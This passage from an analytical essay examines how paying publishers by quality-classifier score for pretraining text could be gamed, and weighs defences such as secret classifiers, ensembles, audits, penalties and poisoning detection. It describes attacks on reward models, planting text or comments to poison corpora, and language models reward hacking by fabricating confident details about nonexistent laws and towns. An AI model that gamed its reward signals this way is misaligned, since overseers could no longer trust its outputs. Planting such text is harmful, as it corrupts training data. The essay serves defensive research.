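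But a developer doesn't need to pay the public for stories about well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues used language models to generate about 11 billion tokens of their documents. Payment would be more useful for honest observations that a model can't generate, such as what happened when someone tried six sealants on the same puncture. But a developer can't tell a real report from an invented one by its quality score, so paying by score would fund both.

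### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could answer much of this with the repeated-rewriting experiment proposed earlier if they also tested the resulting models' values. Besides the pages rewritten only for the score and those rewritten for both score and faithfulness, they would need pages paraphrased without any reward, to show how much of any change comes from using AI-written text alone. They would train models on equal amounts of each version and of the original pages, then give all of them the same post-training, including reinforcement learning.

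The tests should look for the particular changes that the argument predicts:

- To measure unjustified confidence, compare how sure a model sounds with how often it is right, including on questions that have no known answer.
- To measure commercial favouritism, ask for recommendations between products of equal merit, swap their names, and also offer a free alternative.
- To measure uniformity, ask each model contested questions many times and compare the range of positions and arguments.
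- To measure honesty in practice, give it tasks where a false report would earn a better rating.

Researchers would need to run these tests before post-training and after each of its stages, because Lu and colleagues' models refused about equally often after instruction tuning and began to differ only in the next stage. They should also score the answers in more than one way, because a result that reverses when the scoring changes, as the sycophancy ranking did, is not a finding about values.

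Cost is the main obstacle. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that changing the pretraining mix had little effect on how widely bad behaviour spread in small artificial models, but called the equivalent experiment on real language models prohibitively expensive. That seems too pessimistic for moderately sized models. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI. Four versions of the text with three runs each would take 240,000 hours, or about $480,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

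A version that needs less compute could continue training an existing model, as Lu and colleagues did. An effect would be worth following up, but a null result might only mean that the model saw too little filter-pleasing text, since paid text could eventually make up far more than 1% of a corpus.

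## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Raising the threshold helps only while scores are hard to raise, and language models have made raising them easy. A developer that pays for text therefore has to deter gaming in other ways, such as making it harder for sellers to learn what the classifier rewards, penalising those it catches, or making it harder for them to start again under a new name. Researchers have tested some of these defences on other scoring systems, but apparently never on payments for pretraining text.

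### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Keeping the classifier secret makes it harder for publishers to learn what scores well. With FineWeb-Edu's public classifier, a publisher can score many drafts of a puncture guide and submit the best one. With a secret classifier, it has to submit pages, wait for the payments and guess why some earned more. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts but accept that some classifiers may not work well without it.

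Projects that publish their filters give up this protection. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can look up the exact data sources of Olmo or FineWeb and run the same filtering tools, though nobody has measured how much this helps the attacker. They revised comments against Dolma 3's public filters and found no significant gain, but a commenter controls much less of a page than its author does.

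Outsiders can also find faults in a filter more easily when it is public. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could measure the effect of Wikipedia style because anyone can download the classifiers they tested. Other researchers had to run a copy of GPT-3's filter to learn that it favoured school newspapers from wealthier areas. A secret classifier may have similar faults, which its developer has to find without outside help, while publishers can earn money by finding them first. Secrecy also makes publishers harder to predict. Ghalme and colleagues argue that a developer that hides its classifier no longer knows how people will respond to it.

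A developer can allow outside scrutiny without publishing the classifier that currently decides payments. It could publish its grading criteria, as Google did with its 23 questions about Panda, and let outside researchers test the current classifier under contract. It could also release old classifiers after replacing them, but that is riskier because a trick that works on one classifier often works on the next. For example, the rewrites that Yu and Xiong's model learned to make for one grader also scored much higher with DCLM's classifier. The best compromise for a developer that pays by score is probably to keep the current classifier private but let selected testers examine it. Publishing everything is less risky for an open project that pays nobody.

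### Several classifiers at once

Combining classifiers makes a filter harder to fool only if they make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging many scorers cancels their independent errors but leaves any bias they share. Wikipedia-style rewriting raised the average score by 0.30 points with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and by 0.43 and 0.41 with NVIDIA's two. Averaging all three would leave a gain of 0.38, making it a worse defence than FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. All three were built on the same embedding model, so a shared weakness isn't surprising.

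Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training, have the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced gaming, especially if each had been pretrained separately. But the chatbots still learned tricks that raised their scores from every reward model in the group. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws the lesson that choosing different models doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

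Taking the lowest of several scores is stricter than Nemotron-CC's rule of taking the highest, but it may not give better text. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models to score highly on reward models, then had AI judges compare the answers with those from before this training. The judges chose the new answers 66.6% of the time when one reward model set the score, but only 61.4% when the score was the lower of two from reward models of different families. This comparison rests on only two training runs.

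A developer could also pick one of several classifiers at random for each page. If a trick fools only one classifier in three, its average payment drops from 50 cents to about 17, but a trick that fools all three still earns the full amount. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that the developer can do better by publishing the odds than by hiding them, because this gives it more control over how people respond. Some of the paper's methods occasionally accept everyone, which removes the reason to alter anything and lets the developer see what people are really like. In a payment scheme, the developer would then have to buy whatever arrived.

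### Training on known tricks

Adversarial retraining trains a classifier not to reward examples of gaming. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this on search models and reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. To attack a reward model, their software edited the worse of two answers for up to 512 steps, until it outscored the better one.

| Attack on the reward model | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
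|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as swapped letters and repeated words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps chosen using the model's internal numbers | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swaps to words that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Retraining hardly affected accuracy on ordinary text, so this defence has little downside. But it was much less effective against natural-sounding word swaps, the edits a publisher would be most likely to use. These took an average of 83 steps after retraining, up from 49, but the extra steps add very little work when software does the editing.

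Defences against one kind of attack often failed against another. Tamber and colleagues didn't test restyling a whole page, which is the attack that matters most here. They trained some models to give paraphrases similar scores, but attacked those models only with the edits and insertions in the table.

Software that detects AI writing is also less reliable against new tricks. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) tested a detector that tries to identify which model wrote a text that someone has since rewritten. The detector was right at least 99.3% of the time when its training included the same kinds of rewriting, but only 83.4% of the time on restyled text when its training left out style changes. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that training a detector on text paraphrased once also protected it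 against text paraphrased twice, although the second paraphrase only repeats a trick the detector was trained on. A developer usually has to see a new trick before it can train against it, and publishers can earn money from the trick until then.

### Audits and penalties

A human auditor can check things that a classifier can't, such as whether the valve described in a puncture guide exists. Suppose gaming a page nets $0.50, the developer audits one page in 100, and auditors never make mistakes. A page that fails earns nothing and its owner pays a penalty. Out of 100 gamed pages, 99 escape and earn $0.50 each, so the penalty for the other page must be at least

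99 × $0.50 = $49.50

to remove the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a more general condition. If gaming costs no more or less than honest work, it is

*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *V* is the gain from gaming and *L* is the penalty.

If auditors wrongly fail 2% of the honest pages they check, the writer of one honest page in 5,000 loses the 50-cent payment and another $49.50. The loss averages only one cent a page, but a writer with 100 pages has a 2% chance of losing $50, which is everything those pages earned.

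The developer can use smaller penalties if it audits more pages. If each audit costs $5, the choices look like this:

| Pages audited | Penalty needed | Cost of auditing, per page submitted | Chance that an honest writer with 100 pages pays a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $49.50 | $0.05 | 2% |
| 1 in 20 | $9.50 | $0.25 | 10% |
| 1 in 5 | $2.00 | $1.00 | 33% |

In every row, honest writers lose an average of one cent a page. Frequent audits spread the loss over more people, so nobody loses much at once, but a developer who audits one page in five spends twice as much on auditing as on writing.

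Auditors will also miss some gamed pages, and the developer then needs a larger penalty to compensate. With the smallest penalty that removes the gain, an honest writer's average loss per page is

payment × (share of honest pages failed) / (share of gamed pages caught)

If auditors fail 30% of honest pages and catch 60% of gamed ones, honest writers lose half their income. An audit scheme therefore needs auditors who can tell honest pages from gamed ones, however large the penalty.

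People seem able to judge whether a page contains errors. The three annotators who checked deliberately faulty text and code for Zhang and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human verdicts much less, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57. A stronger model that looked up every claim might do better, and would make frequent audits affordable. Deciding whether a correct page contains padding is harder, and auditors would probably agree less about it.

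The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some support for frequent audits with small penalties. For a random share of answers, they replaced the reward model's score with a more reliable one and subtracted a fine if the original score had been much too high. Rarer audits carried larger fines, so the average fine stayed the same. Auditing 2% of answers raised the judges' preference for the trained model from 66.6% to 67.2%, while auditing 20% raised it to 71.4%. The difference is probably partly technical, because rare but huge fines made the training erratic. Unlike the model, a publisher can read about a $49.50 penalty and take it into account without ever having paid one.

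Auditing only suspicious answers gave about the same benefit per audit as auditing at random. It also gave the models a threshold to stay below. Slightly more answers than expected fell just under that threshold, though this could be chance.

Large penalties may also lead to less auditing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which inspectors checked less when the punishment was higher. A developer that charged a $49.50 penalty might similarly be tempted to save money by auditing less.

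### Holding back payment

A developer would struggle to collect $49.50 from an anonymous website. But the developer could hold payments for a year and keep everything it owes an account if any of that account's pages fails an audit. A publisher owed $49.50 for 99 honest pages would then risk losing all of it by gaming one more.

This works less well against accounts with no honest pages. An account with 100 gamed pages has a 37% chance of escaping every audit, so it earns an average of $18.30, while the pages may cost only $1 to generate. An account with 500 gamed pages earns an average of only $1.64, less than the $5 the pages cost. But the owner can split those pages among 50 accounts, which would earn about $226 in total.

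There is little evidence on forfeiture. In the nearest test, Wang and colleagues corrected the scores of 5% of answers without adding a fine, and the judges' preference rose only to 68.0%. The correction removed only the undeserved gain on the audited answer, so it is a weaker measure than forfeiting a year's payments. *Aegon* (2026) proposes a system for selling content to AI companies, with random checks on 5% of sales and suspension for cheating. It argues that this would deter publishers from cheating but doesn't test the claim. The checks establish only that a publisher delivered the page it reported.

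Delaying payment would give the developer time to detect new ways of gaming the quality filter before paying for the text. But the wait would be harder on a freelance writer who needs the money soon than on a newspaper group.

### Making new accounts expensive

Forfeiture works only if opening an account is expensive. The same is true of the payment rules described earlier that resist false names. Suppose a new account can sell only 20 pages in its first year. If each generated page earns a profit of 49 cents, the account is worth at most $9.80 to someone gaming the scheme, so a $10 fee would keep them out. But an honest newcomer could earn only $10 from 20 pages, and the fee would take all of it. A deposit that the developer returns after a year of clean audits would be fairer.

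Bots may be easier to detect from an account's history than from its writing. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) altered bots' posts to match human habits, such as how often people use links and hashtags. The AUC of a detector that read the posts fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while that of a detector that used only the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.981. The second score could not have changed, because the test altered only the text. Bots that also imitated human behaviour might be much harder to catch, and a cheat could buy an old account with a good record.

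### Planted text

Audits and forfeiture do nothing against the sealant manufacturer if it doesn't ask for payment. The developer has to find the planted text instead, and tests of software that does this have had mixed results:

- The researchers behind *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted specially constructed text in a pretraining corpus, and one of NVIDIA's quality classifiers rated all of it as low quality. They had made no attempt to disguise it.
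- Zhang and colleagues ran examples from three published poisoning attacks through standard filters, and the poisoned versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean ones.
- Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, planted ordinary-looking questions in fine-tuning data. The best of the existing detection methods they tried reached an F1 score of only 0.378 and missed most of them.
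- *TraceGuard* (2026) introduces a filter for datasets that mix different kinds of data, such as text and images. It caught a consistently high share of the poison in 19 datasets, while the performance of other filters varied widely.

None of these tests involved fluent product praise in a web-sized corpus. Such praise should be harder to detect because each page looks normal by itself.

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to filtering pipelines. One is to remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. At present, a bad comment can enter the corpus alongside a good guide to fixing punctures, because the page's quality score depends mostly on the guide. Removing every comment would also remove useful ones, such as a reader's warning that the guide names the wrong valve, but only about 3.4% of pages have comments.

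They also suggest weighting pages by provenance, so that a page where anyone can post without an account counts for less. By their figures, this would affect only about 0.8% of pages. The remaining proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page over time. If a guide from 2019 gains five comments recommending the same sealant, the developer can treat it as suspicious. This check would flag every busy forum, so the developer would also need to examine the content of the new comments.

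Website owners could help by requiring people to log in or limiting how fast they can post. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments in the sample, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them. Graf and colleagues tested none of these measures. Most of the measures would not stop someone who owns the whole page, though snapshots could show a developer that the page's style had changed while its facts had not.

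These defences are all harder to apply in languages with less text. It takes about 15 million pages to fill 0.1% of a corpus the size of FineWeb, but only 1,000 to fill the same share of a billion-token corpus. A developer working in a small language also has fewer pages to spare when discarding suspicious ones, and fewer people who could audit them.

### Text from before the payments

Training only on older web snapshots is the only defence here that completely rules out payment-driven gaming, because nobody can add a page to a snapshot taken in, say, 2024. No one seems to have measured how well models trained this way would perform. They would know nothing about newer products, laws or discoveries unless they looked them up, and the older web already contains plenty of text written for search engines.

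Old text may be more useful for checking new text. A developer could train one small model on high-scoring pages from before the payments and another on new pages with the same scores. If the second model did worse, the scores would no longer indicate the same quality. The developer could also use old web pages as the ordinary examples when retraining a classifier like DCLM's. In the earlier example, an honest explanation of flat tyres would keep its score of 0.86 instead of falling to 0.38, but the imitations would keep their high scores too.

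### Paying for documented work

A developer could stop paying by score and pay for work that someone can check. Two reward models that Wang and colleagues used didn't reward finding the right answer. One gave higher scores to confident details but couldn't verify them. Language models trained against it described nonexistent laws, novels and towns as if they were real in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. Models trained against the other invented much less, but left at least two thirds of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

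Suppose a developer offers $300 for an article reporting a day's test of six sealants, with photographs, measurements and receipts. It could afford to spend $50 checking each submission, whereas for a page bought at 50 cents, even a $5 check would cost ten times as much as the page. To cheat, someone would have to fake the evidence as well as the article. The defence works as long as convincing evidence is hard to fake, and image generators are making photographs weaker evidence.

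C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records to files, could help a little. The records can show who made a photograph and whether anyone edited it, and in 2023 Leica began selling a camera that creates them. But most ways of uploading a file remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a missing record proves nothing. A valid record can also be misleading because, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, a signed record can attribute an AI-generated image to a human and still pass the check.

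*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says that the standard was never designed to establish authenticity. A reader therefore still has to decide whether to trust the signer, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out. A signature could confirm which workshop submitted the sealant test, but not whether the workshop carried it out honestly.

There appear to be no trials of paying for pretraining text in this way, and the method couldn't supply text in bulk. A thousand such tests would cost $300,000 and might produce three million tokens, a negligible part of a modern corpus. The method makes more sense for buying facts that a model can't get elsewhere.

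A developer that paid only publishers on a trusted list could do much less checking, because established publishers have reputations to lose. But the list would favour the organisations that already get most of the licensing money, and people would have a reason to buy or hijack a place on it. The developer would also miss unknown writers with useful knowledge, such as a blogger who knows how to fix a rare valve, unless it set aside money for them and accepted that their pages would cost more to check.
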